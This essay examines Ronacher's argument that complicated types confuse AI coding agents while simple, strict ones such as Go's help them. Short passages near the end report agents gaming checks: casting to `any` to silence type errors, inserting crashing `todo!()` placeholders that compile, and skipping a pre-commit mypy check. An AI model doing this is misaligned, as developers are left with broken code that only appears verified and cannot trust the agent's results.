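# Armin Ronacher's "In Support Of Shitty Types": type systems and coding agents

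## What are types, and what does a coding agent do with them?

A type system is the part of a programming language that tracks what kind of value each piece of code works with. AI coding agents write and test code largely on their own. Armin Ronacher's *In Support Of Shitty Types*, a short blog post published on 4 August 2025, argues that complicated type definitions hinder these agents and that simple ones serve them better. Ronacher reached this conclusion through informal tests, and the post contains no figures.

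Ronacher created Flask, a popular Python framework for building websites, and, according to *About Me*, spent a decade at Sentry, whose software collects error reports from running programs. Sentry calls Ronacher its first engineering hire. Ronacher announced the departure in *I'm Leaving Sentry* (2025) and that year co-founded a startup, Earendil, which has since acquired Pi, an open-source coding agent, according to AI Engineer's *The Friction Is Your Judgment*.

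### The loop, and why output is expensive

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it has finished a programming task. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent. A program on the developer's machine combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this prompt to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt to the model again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the manual page for a rival agent, describes a typical run for the request "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the errors,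 searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again.

Because the program keeps appending to the prompt, whatever a command printed at the third step is normally still there at the thirtieth. But a model can only take a limited amount of text into account at once. This is its context, which engineers count in tokens (words or fragments of words). Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in answer to a single request and use up the context. Past some threshold, Codex "compacts" the conversation by replacing it with a much shorter stand-in. Claude Code does something similar, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can get lost that way.

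Well before the context reaches its limit, though, a model recalls any particular thing in it less accurately as tokens are added. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* calls this "context rot". The decline is gradual, and steeper in some models than in others, but Anthropic reports it for all of them. So a page of irrelevant output makes an agent's recall somewhat worse even when there is plenty of room left.

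In *FlowPlan*, Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real issues in software projects. The agent used an average of 3.7 million tokens per issue. Of those, 98% were cache reads, meaning text that the model had already processed in an earlier call. Providers bill these tokens at a discount, but they take up just as much of the context. For one issue, in the Ansible project, the agent needed 50 model calls and 2.70 million tokens, or about 54,000 tokens a call. It made its first edit at call 29 and spent the remaining 21 calls testing and checking. Overall, with this model and benchmark, about two-thirds of all tokens came after the first substantive edit, as the agent re-read files, inspected its changes and ran tests.

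Most of the text in an agent's context comes from tools. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) reports that operations that read files and directories account for 76.1% of tokens in a different agent, Mini-SWE-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that tool output also took up the largest share of the context in sessions from newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. None of these three papers counted type errors separately, so we don't know how much of the tool output has to do with types. But the type checker's error messages and the files in which a library defines its types, which are the two things Ronacher worries about, are both tool output.

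Unless the agent compacts the conversation, the model processes a long error message in every later call. If a command prints 2,000 tokens of errors after the tenth call of a 50-call session, that adds up to 80,000 tokens over the remaining 40 calls.

### One bug, three languages

A type specifies what kind of value a variable, argument or result may be, such as a number, a string (a piece of text) or a list of users. A type checker is a program that reads code without running it and reports where the code breaks its types. The programmer writes some of those types, and the checker can infer others.

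Here is a small function in TypeScript, which is JavaScript with types added. It adds a shipping fee to a price.

```ts
function total(price: number, shipping: number) {
  return price + shipping;
}

console.log(total("20", 5));
```

The last line has a bug. The quotation marks around the 20 make it a string, but the function takes a number. This mistake is common because whatever a customer types into a web form reaches the program as a string.

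Without the two `: number` annotations, the code is plain JavaScript, and it runs and prints 205. In JavaScript, a plus sign between a string and a number joins them, so a customer who owes 25 gets a bill for 205. There is no error message, and the bug surfaces when somebody looks at the bill or a test compares the total with the right answer. Other type mistakes do cause an error. *Start using TypeScript* gives the example of a function that converts text to capitals but receives the number 42. JavaScript stops with an error in that case, but only when the running program reaches the faulty line.

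With the annotations in place, TypeScript's checker catches the bug before anything runs. It reports that an argument of type "string" is not assignable to a parameter of type "number", and it gives the line. But the program can run without being checked, so somebody has to run the checker. Browsers can't execute TypeScript, so a tool first has to turn it into JavaScript, mainly by deleting the types, which is called type erasure. TypeScript's *The Basics* explains that the official compiler still writes out the JavaScript after reporting type errors, unless the developer sets `noEmitOnError`. This lets a team move working JavaScript to TypeScript without type errors stopping the program from running.

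Other tools skip the check. Bun, a program for running JavaScript and TypeScript outside a browser, runs TypeScript files without checking their types. Node.js, which is older and more widely used, now does the same by default. It replaces the type annotations with blank space and does not check types, according to Node.js' *Modules*. So under Bun or Node.js the function above prints 205, as it does in plain JavaScript, despite the `: number` annotation. *What happens when Bun runs a TypeScript file* gives a shorter example, in which a variable declared as a number holds the string "3000" and Bun prints 3000 without an error.

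By contrast, the compiler for Go, a language from Google, must translate the whole program before any of it can run, and it checks types as it does so. If the same function is written in Go and given the same string, the compiler stops at that call and reports that it cannot use a string as an integer, and the program can't run until someone fixes the error.

This difference determines when a coding agent learns of the error. In Go, the agent sees it the first time it tries to run the code, probably within an edit or two of the mistake. In TypeScript, where types are erased, the agent can run the code, see plausible output, and keep building. It learns that `price` is a string when it next runs the type checker, if it runs one, and by then a dozen other functions may depend on that.

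### Expressiveness and enforcement

Type systems differ in expressiveness, which is how much a programmer can specify about a program using types, and in enforcement, which is whether code with type errors can still run. This subject requires keeping the two separate, though people often conflate them when they describe a language as having "strong" or "good" types.

*Revenge of the Types* (Ronacher, 2014) argues that type systems differ most in how much information they give someone reasoning about the code. "List of integers" gives a reader more information than "list", particularly when the list is empty and there are no elements to inspect. Rust goes further. A Rust function that looks up a user and might not find one returns an "option" type, which holds either a user or nothing, and code that doesn't handle the "nothing" case will not compile. TypeScript goes further still in some ways,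 for instance with conditional types, which the checker computes from other types by an if-then-else rule.

None of that settles what happens to code that gets its types wrong.

| | What the types can state | What happens to code with a type error |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript with JSDoc comments | Usually a rough label for each argument and result | It runs |
| Python with type hints | A good deal, such as lists of one type, or a choice between several types | It runs; a separate checker can report the error |
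| TypeScript | A great deal, including types computed from other types | It runs by default under Bun and Node.js; a project can choose to block it |
| Go | Fairly little, mostly which fields and methods a value has | It does not compile |
| Rust | A great deal, including whether a value may be absent | It does not compile |

JSDoc is a convention for describing types in comments, which JavaScript ignores when it runs. TypeScript's checker can read these comments, so they can be more useful than the table suggests, but most people use them as hints for people reading the code.

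For the TypeScript row, enforcement depends on how a team has set up its project. Bun has a `--check` option that checks the types first and does not run the file if it finds an error. Deno, another program for running TypeScript, also lets type errors through unless the developer asks for a check. Checking makes TypeScript about as strict as Go when a program is run, although the types can still contain deliberate escape hatches. The types serve only as documentation if the check is off. Two developers who report opposite experiences with agents and TypeScript may have different settings.

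The distinction also matters for reading the 2025 post, whose title suggests that it is only about expressiveness. Ronacher's assessment of both Go and JSDoc is favorable. Both have modest types, but they are at opposite ends of the table on enforcement.

### What types do for a person at a keyboard

Programmers like types partly because they catch errors, but for many that may not be the main reason. Most encounter types through their editor. A language server analyses the project continuously in the background and sends its results to the editor through a standard called the Language Server Protocol, or LSP. When a programmer types three letters of a method's name, the editor offers the rest. If they pass a string where a number belongs, the editor underlines it in red before they save the file. TypeScript's listed editor features also include automatic fixes for common errors, jumping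 from a variable to its definition, and finding everywhere a variable appears.

All this takes little of a human programmer's attention. Someone in the middle of a thought can ignore the suggestions and leave the red line for later, and errors that exist only because a line is half-written vanish when the line is complete. When an agent has access to a language server (Ronacher wrote in August 2025 that most did not), the server's information enters the model's context as text, and it stays there after the error is gone. So feedback that helps a person in an editor won't necessarily help an agent as much, or at all.

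### Ronacher on types before the agents

In his earlier writing, Ronacher objects specifically to types in Python. That writing doesn't fit someone who never cared for types, though the phrase "shitty types" in this post's title could give that impression.

*Revenge of the Types* appeared in August 2014, while Python's developers were discussing whether to add type annotations to the language. Ronacher admitted to barely understanding the theory of type systems, but cared about them because they affect how a library feels to use. Ronacher liked Rust and C# and expected a future "with powerful type systems", but hoped that Python would stay out of it. Ronacher argued that static types only make sense if you can work out how two types relate, and in Python you often can't. For example, if a function is declared to accept a dictionary (a table of keys and values), it was unclear whether that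 included an object that merely behaves like one, or a customized version of the built-in kind. Python had no specification to settle such questions, only the behaviour of its main interpreter, including its quirks. Ronacher thought that annotations would therefore be spotty at best and might even lead people to design worse libraries.

Python added type hints the following year. By the time of *Untyped Python* (Ronacher, 2023), the complaints had become more practical: the syntax was complicated, and mypy, a widely used checker, was slow. The post is partly a fond memory of working without types. Ronacher recalled that wrong types constantly caused errors in production, but each crash sent an email with a readable trace that included the lines of source code, and that was enough to work with. Ronacher still saw "undeniable utility" in typing and concluded that "types add value and they add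 cost." In a postscript, Ronacher judged that, as of December 2023, adding types to Python was not worth the time it took, while TypeScript leaned towards being worth it. Ronacher thought that might change for Python one day and promised to look again.

Ronacher opens the 2025 post from much the same position. He says he loves Rust and TypeScript, and grants that you would naturally expect good types to be great for coding agents too.

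## Why does Ronacher think complicated types hinder coding agents?

Ronacher concedes that an agent performs well when it writes TypeScript and adds types as it goes. He doesn't know whether it does better than it would in plain JavaScript, but the types don't seem to hurt. He sees problems instead when the agent gets type information back from a tool or from a library's files.

### Language servers and compiler errors

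Ronacher tried some agents with access to a language server and saw no meaningful benefit. The server slowed the agent down and filled its context. The agent got better results from running the compiler and reading the type errors as text.

He also thinks that models had too little training with language servers to use the information well. That is a guess about the cause, whereas he could observe the delay and the clutter directly. If he is right, a later model could make better use of the same server, but more training wouldn't shorten the server's output.

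In *A Language For Agents*, Ronacher (2026) added a more practical reason, which is that the language server has to be running and often isn't. An agent may be reading an incomplete snippet from documentation or a few files pulled from a GitHub repository. Agents also tend to skip consulting the server if they can. In the same post, he complains about languages that let programmers omit types wherever the compiler can infer them. This saves typing, but the reader then needs a language server or a compiler error to find out an expression's type. He still wants type information, but in the source code, which the agent reads anyway.

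### When should the agent check its types?

It also matters when the type checker runs. Tools such as Bun discard types, so an agent that skips the type checker can still get its program running and move on. Ronacher calls this "bad progress" because the agent has to come back later and clean up.

But adding a type check made the agent perform worse in Ronacher's tests. The agent got the code running first and ran the check only at the end, possibly long after it had made the type errors. It sometimes got stuck in a loop trying to fix them, which wasted a lot of context. He writes that checking after every edit uses even more context.

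Both schedules can go wrong, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent needs 30 edits to build a feature, and the checker uses 100 tokens to report each type error. In the third edit, the agent gives a function the wrong return type, and 12 later pieces of code depend on it.

If the agent waits until the end to run the check, the report lists 13 errors and takes 1,300 tokens. If the agent then needs six rounds of repairs, each using 1,500 tokens to re-read a file, edit it and run the check again, that adds 9,000 tokens, for a total of 10,300.

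If the agent type-checks after every edit, it catches the bad return type at once and fixes it using 1,500 tokens. But edits often leave a program temporarily inconsistent, for example when the agent has changed a function but not yet the code that calls it. Suppose 20 of the edits do this, and each produces a 600-token report of six errors. These reports add 12,000 tokens, for a total of 13,500, and most of them concern errors the agent was about to fix anyway. They also arrive while the agent is still building the feature, so they stay in context for much of its work.

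With these numbers, Ronacher is right that checking after every edit uses more tokens. But with five inconsistent edits instead of 20, the total falls to 4,500 tokens, and checking after every edit uses far fewer than the alternative. The result depends on how the agent orders its edits and how long the error reports are. An obvious compromise, which Ronacher doesn't discuss, is to run the check whenever the agent finishes a self-contained change.

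His comparison between checking and not checking has a problem too. An agent with a type check has to get the types right as well as make the program run, so we should expect it to use more context than an agent that can stop once the program runs. Ronacher also doesn't specify whether "worse performance" means slower runs, more tokens or worse code at the end.

### A type that has to be worked out

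Ronacher says this "gets really bad" when the types are complicated. In the example above, if each error took 400 tokens to report instead of 100, the 20 reports on half-finished work would total 48,000 tokens. He blames TypeScript libraries that overuse constructs such as conditional types, and thinks language models have little idea how to read them.

Here is a small conditional type.

```ts
type ElementOf<T> = T extends (infer U)[] ? U : T;
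```

`T` stands for whatever type the programmer supplies. The part before the question mark tests whether `T` is a list (in TypeScript, `string[]` means a list of strings), and `infer U` gives the name `U` to the type of the list's elements. The result is `U` if the test succeeds and `T` otherwise.

- `ElementOf<string[]>` is `string`. A list of strings passes the test, and its elements are strings.
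- `ElementOf<number>` is `number`. A number is not a list, so it comes back as it was.

TypeScript's *Conditional Types*, the handbook page that Ronacher links to, has almost the same example under the name `Flatten`. It also explains a rule that is easy to miss. If the supplied type is a choice between several types, the checker applies the condition to each one separately and combines the results. So `ElementOf<string[] | number>`, where the input is either a number or a list of strings, becomes `string | number`. Square brackets around both sides of `extends` make the checker test the choice as a whole. That test fails because a number is not a list, so the result is `string[] | number`.

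One such type is manageable, but libraries build them out of one another, so a reader has to evaluate the inner types to understand the outer ones. A person can hover over a name in an editor and have the language server do this, but an agent that reads the library's files as text has to do it itself. This is slightly at odds with Ronacher's view of language servers, since they are good at evaluating types.

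Ronacher's example is TanStack Router, a library that decides which page of a web application to show for each address. Its declaration files (`.d.ts`) list the library's types without its working code. He reports that a model with access to these files "doesn't understand any of it". He says it guesses, sometimes badly, and responds to type errors with all kinds of changes that don't help.

He also mentions the library's "forward declaration stuff", by which he probably means declaration merging, where an application adds to a type that the library has already defined. TanStack instructs developers to create their router and then write this:

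```ts
declare module '@tanstack/react-router' {
  interface Register {
    router: typeof router
  }
}
```

The library's types can now take account of the application's own pages, so the checker can reject a link to a page that doesn't exist. But no single file contains all the type information. The declaration files contain an empty slot, and to find out what goes in it, the agent has to work out the type of `router` from the application's code. That type depends on every page in the application.

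According to skills.sh's *Type Safety*, a set of instructions for agents that use TanStack Router, the most common agent mistake is to add annotations and casts to values whose types the checker has already inferred. A cast overrides the checker by declaring that a value has a certain type. Each cast hides real errors and stops the correct type from reaching the rest of the program. This sounds like the unhelpful manipulations Ronacher describes, although neither source includes figures on how often it happens.

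But some of the trouble with this library has nothing to do with types. Two months earlier, in *Agentic Coding Recommendations*, Ronacher complained that TanStack Router puts dollar signs in file names. An agent would try to edit `$param.tsx`, the command line would treat `$param` as a variable, and the agent would edit `.tsx` instead.

### Programmers had the same complaint

In May 2025, software consultant Paolo Scanferla made a similar argument about people in *Hyper-Typing*. He agrees that precise types have benefits. For example, a function that prints one property of an object can be loosely typed to accept any object and any property name, but then it has to check when it runs that the property exists. With strict types, TypeScript rejects a request for property "b" of an object that only has "a", so the function doesn't need its own check.

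But some libraries push this so far that Scanferla finds them almost unusable. The main example is TanStack Form, from the same family as TanStack Router. Its `FieldMeta` type takes 17 parameters like the `T` above and combines two other types that each take the same 17. Scanferla began to follow the definition after reformatting the file and studying it for a couple of minutes, but doubted that anything so clever helped the library's users. Having to write out a type like this usually led Scanferla to cast to `any`, which turns off checking for that value and loses more safety than the precise types had added. Scanferla now prefers libraries with less accurate types.

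One Hacker News commenter (2025) avoids this problem by reading TypeScript's long error messages from the bottom up until the mismatch appears, and says this has never failed, "even with super complex types". TanStack's *TypeScript* documentation now advises developers not to write out full parameter lists by hand, and offers shorter named types instead.

The two complaints are similar, which suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the types, not just from quirks of 2025 models. Still, Scanferla made some progress in a couple of minutes, and the commenter has a method that works. If people can read these types with some effort, a better model may be able to as well.

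### Python's type checkers

Ronacher thinks the problem is even worse in Python, because its type checkers disagree about how type checking should work. In his testing, the model had trouble resolving errors from any checker other than mypy. He adds that it isn't universally bad, but when he hit a complex error that he couldn't resolve himself, the model often failed too or needed several attempts.

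These three lines of Python are enough to produce a disagreement.

```python
x = []
x.append(1)
x.append("foo")
```

The first line creates an empty list, and the others add a number and a string. *Python Type Checker Comparison*, a series by the developers of the newer checker Pyrefly, explains that Mypy and Pyrefly infer from the first addition that `x` is a list of integers, so they report an error on the last line. Pyright and ty let `x` hold anything and report nothing. An agent that moves between projects can therefore get an error in one project for code that passes in another.

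Python's typing specification doesn't settle this case, and the checkers vary widely in how fully they follow the rules it does have. In another post in the series, Pyrefly reports that in early March 2026 pyright fully passed 97.8% of the 139 tests in the official suite, against 58.3% for mypy and 53.2% for ty. Some of the tests cover cases that rarely come up, so these percentages don't directly show how often the checkers disagree on everyday code.

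The model did best with mypy, even though mypy follows the specification much less closely than pyright does. For years mypy was the de facto standard, so models were probably trained on far more of its error messages than other type checkers'. If that explains the result, the Python example shows the effect of familiarity and doesn't tell us much about complicated types.

### Go's simple, strict types

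Go is Ronacher's "shining example" of types that help an agent. A Go interface lists the methods that a value must have. *Stringers*, a page of Go's official tutorial, describes one of the most common interfaces.

```go
type Stringer interface {
    String() string
}
```

Any type with a method called `String` that takes no arguments and returns a string satisfies this interface, and the programmer doesn't have to declare it. To find out whether a `User` type fits, an agent can search for its `String` method and read one line. With `ElementOf`, by contrast, the agent has to test a pattern, keep track of what `U` stands for, and remember the special rule for choices.

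Go's rule is so simple partly because it is rigid. Go's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* gives the example of an interface whose `Open` method must return a `Reader`, meaning anything the program can read data from. A type whose `Open` method returns a file doesn't satisfy the interface, even though a file is a `Reader`. Go's developers admit that their type system does less for the programmer in such cases, but they think a rule this easy to state is worth it.

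Ronacher also credits Go's structural interfaces, but they can't be what sets Go apart. TypeScript's interfaces are structural too, while Java, which he praises at the end of the post, makes programmers declare which interfaces a class implements. Go and Java do share fairly simple types and a compiler that rejects code with type errors.

However, the compiler can only enforce what the types can express. The FAQ describes a Go function that appears to report "no error" when it succeeds, but its caller always sees an error because of how Go stores error values. The function still compiles, so an agent would need a test to catch the bug.

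### Strict types or rough ones?

Ronacher says he doesn't really know what to do with his observations, but he thinks they suggest "a lot more value" in best-effort types such as JSDoc comments, because a model only needs a rough idea of what type an object probably is. He considers it more important that the type's name in an error message match its name in the source. If an agent passes the wrong type to a function that takes a `SearchParams`, and the error message mentions `SearchParams`, the agent can search the project for its definition. If the checker prints the type in its fully expanded form instead, there may be nothing to search for.

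This conclusion is odd, given that Ronacher praises Go for its strictness. If TypeScript's problem is that the agent learns of its type errors too late, JSDoc should be worse, because without a checker the agent may never learn of them.

Low expressiveness explains part of this. A JSDoc comment that labels an argument as a `User` gives a reader about as much information as the same label in Go. Both take a few tokens and need no working out, so it makes sense to like both if the main difficulty with types is *reading* them. Low expressiveness doesn't explain why Ronacher would like both ways of handling errors, which are opposites.

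Perhaps an agent can do well with either strict type checking or none. In Go, it has to fix type errors straight away, and the errors are usually short. With JSDoc and no checker, it gets no type errors to fix, and tests have to catch its mistakes. TypeScript with a late check is worse than either, because the agent gets working code first and a long list of errors afterwards. Ronacher doesn't make this argument, but it fits what he describes. By February 2026 he favored strictness. In *A Language For Agents*, he complains that TypeScript code often runs even though it fails its type checks, which "can gaslight the agent", and writes, "Ideally it either runs or doesn't".

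Ronacher's examples from 2025 can't show whether simplicity or strictness matters more. Go is simple and strict, while TypeScript, as he used it, was complicated and lax, so either difference could explain why agents did better with Go. To separate the two, he would need results from Rust, which is complicated and strict, and from JavaScript with JSDoc, which is simple and lax, but the post includes neither. Go also differs from TypeScript in other ways that he thinks help agents, such as having a more stable set of libraries.

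### What Ronacher left out

Ronacher writes that Go and Java are "measurably in a very good spot", but he reports no measurements. He also doesn't name the models he used, the tasks he gave them, or the number of runs. His June 2025 post, which he expected "to age very poorly", gives some idea of the likely setup. At that time he mostly used Claude Code, exclusively with Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet model, and had compared languages on his own workload.

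If he worked the same way in August, his findings come from one model on one programmer's projects, and he judged the results himself, knowing which setup produced them. Someone who works with an agent every day can probably tell that TanStack Router's types hopelessly confuse it. A slight effect of type checks on average performance, good or bad, would be much harder to spot by eye, because an agent's runs vary even on the same task. So his report about TanStack Router deserves more trust than his claim that type checks made performance worse.

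## Which languages does he recommend for agents, and how have other developers responded?

Ronacher (2025) strongly recommended Go for new backends, the parts of an application that run on a server, in June, two months before his post about types. He had compared how agents did in different languages on his own work. He gave five reasons for choosing Go, most of them unrelated to types: the way Go code passes data around, its test caching, its simplicity, its structural interfaces and its stable libraries.

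Go programs usually hand request data, such as a deadline or the current user's ID, from one function to the next in a `context`. (This has nothing to do with a model's context.) The function has to list it among its arguments:

```go
func loadInvoice(ctx context.Context, id string) (Invoice, error)
```

This line shows an agent that it must supply a `ctx`, and the compiler rejects a call without one. Python can pass the same kind of data implicitly, so a function may depend on data that doesn't appear in its first line.

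Go caches test results, so it reruns only the tests that a change could affect. The agent can run the same command every time without working out which tests matter. Ronacher found that agents working in Rust sometimes fail because they get the syntax of the test command wrong.

He cites Rob Pike, one of Go's designers, on the language's simplicity. Pike described Go as suitable for developers who aren't equipped to handle a complex language, and Ronacher thinks the same is true of agents. Go's structural interfaces are predictable for a model, for the reasons he repeated in August. Its libraries also change slowly and rarely break old code, so what a model learned about them in training is less likely to be out of date than what it learned about JavaScript's.

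Only simplicity and structural interfaces have much to do with the type system. If agents do better in Go, cached tests and stable libraries may explain part of the difference, but Ronacher leaves them out of the August post and attributes the difference to the types.

### His complaints about Python

Python was Ronacher's first choice for working with agents. Most of his complaints about it in June weren't about types. One was about pytest, a popular testing tool.

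```python
def test_login(client):
    assert client.get("/login").status_code == 200
```

This code has no import to show the agent where `client` comes from. Pytest looks for a function with that name, often in another file, runs it, and passes in the result. He also saw agents get confused by asynchronous code, where a program handles several tasks at once and a task can end up attached to the wrong scheduler.

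Python can also slow agents down, because they often start new processes and write small test scripts, and an entire application can take a long time to load. He compares a tool that runs in 3 milliseconds with one that compiles for 5 seconds and then needs a minute to start up and connect to its databases. Over 40 runs, the first takes about a tenth of a second and the second takes 43 minutes. Sentry's software was so slow to reload that he wrote a module that watched a folder and ran any Python file the agent put there.

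He makes an exception for his own framework, Flask, which he says models handle well because it changes so little.

In the Hacker News discussion of the June post, one commenter said they gave an agent a file with 38 mypy errors and came back 15 minutes later to find them dealt with. The commenter questioned one of the changes but decided it was right. This is only one file, but it fits Ronacher's later observation that mypy's errors are the ones models can handle.

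### Ten programs per language

He described a more specific test in The Pragmatic Engineer's *Python, Go, Rust, TypeScript and AI with Armin Ronacher* (2025), a podcast interview from October. He had an agent write "a certain type of program" ten times in different languages and counted how often it passed. Go did much better than both Python and Rust. He thinks this is because Go's abstractions are "very thin", meaning little happens that isn't visible in the code.

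This may be what he had in mind in August when he called Go "measurably" good, but in the interview he gives no pass rates and doesn't name the program or the model. Ten runs can reveal a large difference but not a moderate one. Suppose Go had passed nine times and Python five. If the agent were equally good at both, a gap at least that wide would still come up about one time in seven. With nine passes against three, it would come up about one time in fifty. He also tested only one type of program, which Go may happen to suit, and more runs wouldn't fix that.

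The Rust result adds a comparison that the August post lacks, with a language whose types are both strict and complicated. If only strictness mattered, Rust should have done about as well as Go. The result suggests that simplicity matters too, though Rust's slow compilation and its memory rules, which Go lacks, could also explain it.

Ronacher chose Go for his startup partly because of agents. He also considered it a pragmatic language for web services, and the company's software had to parse a lot of email, which he didn't think JavaScript was good at. He decided against TypeScript on the server mainly because of npm, the JavaScript package collection, and not because of complicated types. He felt he needed at least 500 dependencies to be productive there, which made him uneasy.

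He also told The Pragmatic Engineer that when Sentry's customers adopted TypeScript, he never felt it changed their JavaScript error rates much. He said any effect was "unmeasurable". Types might have prevented some errors while encouraging people to build more complex software, which then failed in new ways. For example, a type checker can't help when another service sends an empty value that the types rule out. This is an impression of code that people wrote, mostly before agents, but it's a reason not to assume that passing a type check means fewer failures in production.

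huizhou92, in *Why Go Might Be a Better Language Than Python*, quotes more of his complaints about Python from a podcast. Models have seen Django, Flask and machine-learning programmers write Python in very different styles, and they mix them up. They also sometimes reach for pip, the older package installer, after he has told them to use uv. The blogger, who mostly writes Go, has had the same trouble with Python projects. Both problems come from Python's variety, and simpler types wouldn't solve them.

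### What he wanted by February 2026

Ronacher was still using Go with agents in January 2026, when he had one translate his template engine from Rust to Go (Ronacher, 2026, *Porting MiniJinja to Go With an Agent*). The port took about 45 minutes of his active time. The agent worked for 3 hours while he watched and another 7 alone.

In *A Language For Agents*, published that February, Ronacher writes that he now routinely uses JavaScript where he would once have used Python, because "the agent does much better with TypeScript". That is a stronger endorsement than in August, when he said only that adding types did no harm. He doesn't rank TypeScript against Go, though, so his advice from June may well stand.

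His objection to npm had probably weakened too. He needed an Ethernet driver in JavaScript, but the existing ones were in Rust, C and Go. Having the agent write a new one was easier than connecting JavaScript to one of those. If an agent can write a missing library, a language's existing libraries matter less, and a project can do without some of its dependencies.

Most of the post is about what a new language for agents should look like. Ronacher thinks many existing languages leave out information because their designers assumed that typing it out was a chore. His main example is heavy type inference.

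```ts
const rows = await loadOrders(user);
const rows: Order[] = await loadOrders(user);
```

If `loadOrders` returns a list of orders, the checker treats these two lines the same way, but only the second gives a reader a name to search for. He points out that inferred types also make reviewing harder for people, who now have more code to review.

Ronacher's advice to write explicit types doesn't suit every library. TanStack Router relies on type inference, and the instructions for agents that use it warn against annotating types the checker has already inferred. A developer who follows his advice may have to avoid such libraries.

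He also wants other things to be easy to find with a plain text search. In Go, programmers usually have to write `context.Context`, with the package name in front, where other languages would allow just `Context`. He dislikes files that only pass on definitions from elsewhere, because the agent may import from the wrong place or read too many files looking for the right one. Agents also have trouble with macros, which are code that generates other code. They handle generics somewhat better, since generics mostly repeat one structure with different placeholders. A list of `T` works like a list of anything else, so by this reasoning an agent should find it much easier than a conditional type, whose structure depends on `T`.

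In some ways he wants types to state *more* than Go's do. He has experimented with a marker that shows which outside resources a function uses. In that style, a function that reads the clock might look like this:

```text
fn makeQuote(price: Money) -> Quote
    needs { time }
```

If the agent forgets the marker, a formatting tool adds it to the function and to the functions that call it. An agent writing a test can then see that it has to supply a fake clock. He also leans towards having functions return their errors as typed results, since agents tend to catch every exception they can and recover badly. So by February he wanted types written out where the agent would read them, rather than types that express as little as possible.

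He doesn't say in the post that he has changed his mind about anything. The table shows which of his points from August he repeated, changed or left out.

| August 2025 | February 2026 | |
|---|---|---|
| Go suits agents well | He still praises Go, mostly for its package names, layout and cached tests | Kept |
| Type-erased TypeScript lets an agent make "bad progress" | Code that runs despite failed checks misleads the agent | Kept |
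| Language servers slow agents down and fill their context | The server often isn't running, so the source should contain the information | Refined |
| Type names in errors should match the source | Everything should be easy to find by text search | Refined |
| Complicated types confuse models | Macros are hard for agents, generics less so; he doesn't mention conditional types | Refined |
| Adding a type check made performance worse | He wants one command that both lints and compiles | Dropped |
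| Best-effort hints such as JSDoc may be enough | Types should be explicit, and code should either run or not | Dropped |

His views on strictness changed the most, although strict enforcement was already part of his case for Go.

### Other developers on types and agents

Hacker News, Lobsters, Reddit and developers' blogs have no known direct replies to the August post. But others were writing about agents and types around the same time, and the debate has continued.

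Solmaz (2025) made what looks like the opposite case in *Typed languages are better suited for vibecoding*, published the day before Ronacher's post. (Vibecoding means having a model write code without looking at it closely.) Solmaz had stopped choosing Python by default and was running projects in TypeScript, Rust and Go without being fluent in any of them. Once a project reached a certain size, Solmaz found Claude Code faster and safer with Rust than with Python. On a TypeScript project, the agent ran the type checker after each task and made sure the code compiled before committing it. Changes of 3,000 to 5,000 lines, made in a few hours, didn't break anything.

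Solmaz's agent checks types less often than after every edit but more often than once at the end, which avoids much of the trouble Ronacher complained about with those two schedules. Both developers could be right, because they made different comparisons. Solmaz compared type-checked TypeScript with Python, while Ronacher compared agents with and without a type check. Solmaz also defends types in general and doesn't discuss complicated ones.

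Solmaz (hosolmaz) shared the article on Hacker News, where some commenters had run into the problem Ronacher describes. lukev wrote that the worst thing agents do is get stuck trying to fix an error, and that in TypeScript this is "almost always type-related" and often ends with the agent casting values to `any`. herrington_d had seen this too, and had also seen agents give up on complex type errors in Rust and insert `todo!()`. This placeholder compiles but crashes if the program reaches it.

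Someone suggested a rule that forbids `any`. In herrington_d's experience, this doesn't always work "due to complex type definitions", and fixing the violations takes extra time and tool calls. Of all the comments, herrington_d's comes closest to Ronacher's argument.

Others in the Hacker News thread reported the reverse. One found agents much more productive with TypeScript and the interface library React, because they could use the type annotations to fix errors quickly. The same commenter recommended TanStack Query, which is from the same family as the router that Ronacher's agent couldn't understand. Another had Python agents write type annotations and run a checker, and saw large gains in correctness with slightly more iteration. This comparison is better than most because the language stayed the same. But a third commenter got excellent results from Claude Code in plain JavaScript and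 worse ones in TypeScript, where the agent spread its code over more files and struggled to find things.

Agents could have trouble with mypy too. One commenter wrote that Claude and Gemini sometimes struggled with its errors and then skipped the check that was set to run before each commit.

Several commenters asked for proper tests, and one gave a good reason to distrust reports like Solmaz's: a developer who isn't fluent in a language can't easily judge the code an agent writes in it. The commenter had been impressed by agents' web code but didn't feel qualified to say whether it was any good.

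The later contributions are mostly about whether to have types at all. In January 2026, Cassidy Williams presented types as a safety net for code you didn't write in GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*. She cites a study of compilation errors and reports that TypeScript had become the most used language on GitHub by August 2025, with about 2.6 million developers, 66% more than a year earlier. Williams thinks AI contributed to this but also credits frameworks that set up new projects in TypeScript by default. The growth reflects what developers chose, not how well agents work with the language. GitHub also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a coding agent and belongs to Microsoft, which develops TypeScript.

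Williams doesn't discuss how complicated types should be, but welcomes optional and gradual typing as well as stricter kinds, which is compatible with Ronacher's interest in rough hints.

Simon Willison (2026), a co-creator of the Python framework Django, changed his mind about types that February after more than 25 years of programming. He had resisted them because writing them slowed down his experiments, but he says this matters much less "if a coding agent is doing all that typing for me". Willison doesn't address Ronacher's complaint that agents have trouble reading types and fixing type errors.

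Google comes closer to Ronacher's position. In August 2026, Balahan and Seroter (2026) argued in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering* that agents have made writing code fast, so reviewing it is now the slow part. They say Go helps because it deliberately limits complex abstractions and its standard formatter makes everyone's code look alike. Its compiler also rejects type errors quickly, so an agent can fix them before a person sees the code. They agree with Ronacher that simplicity and strictness both help, although they care more about the human reviewer than he did in August.

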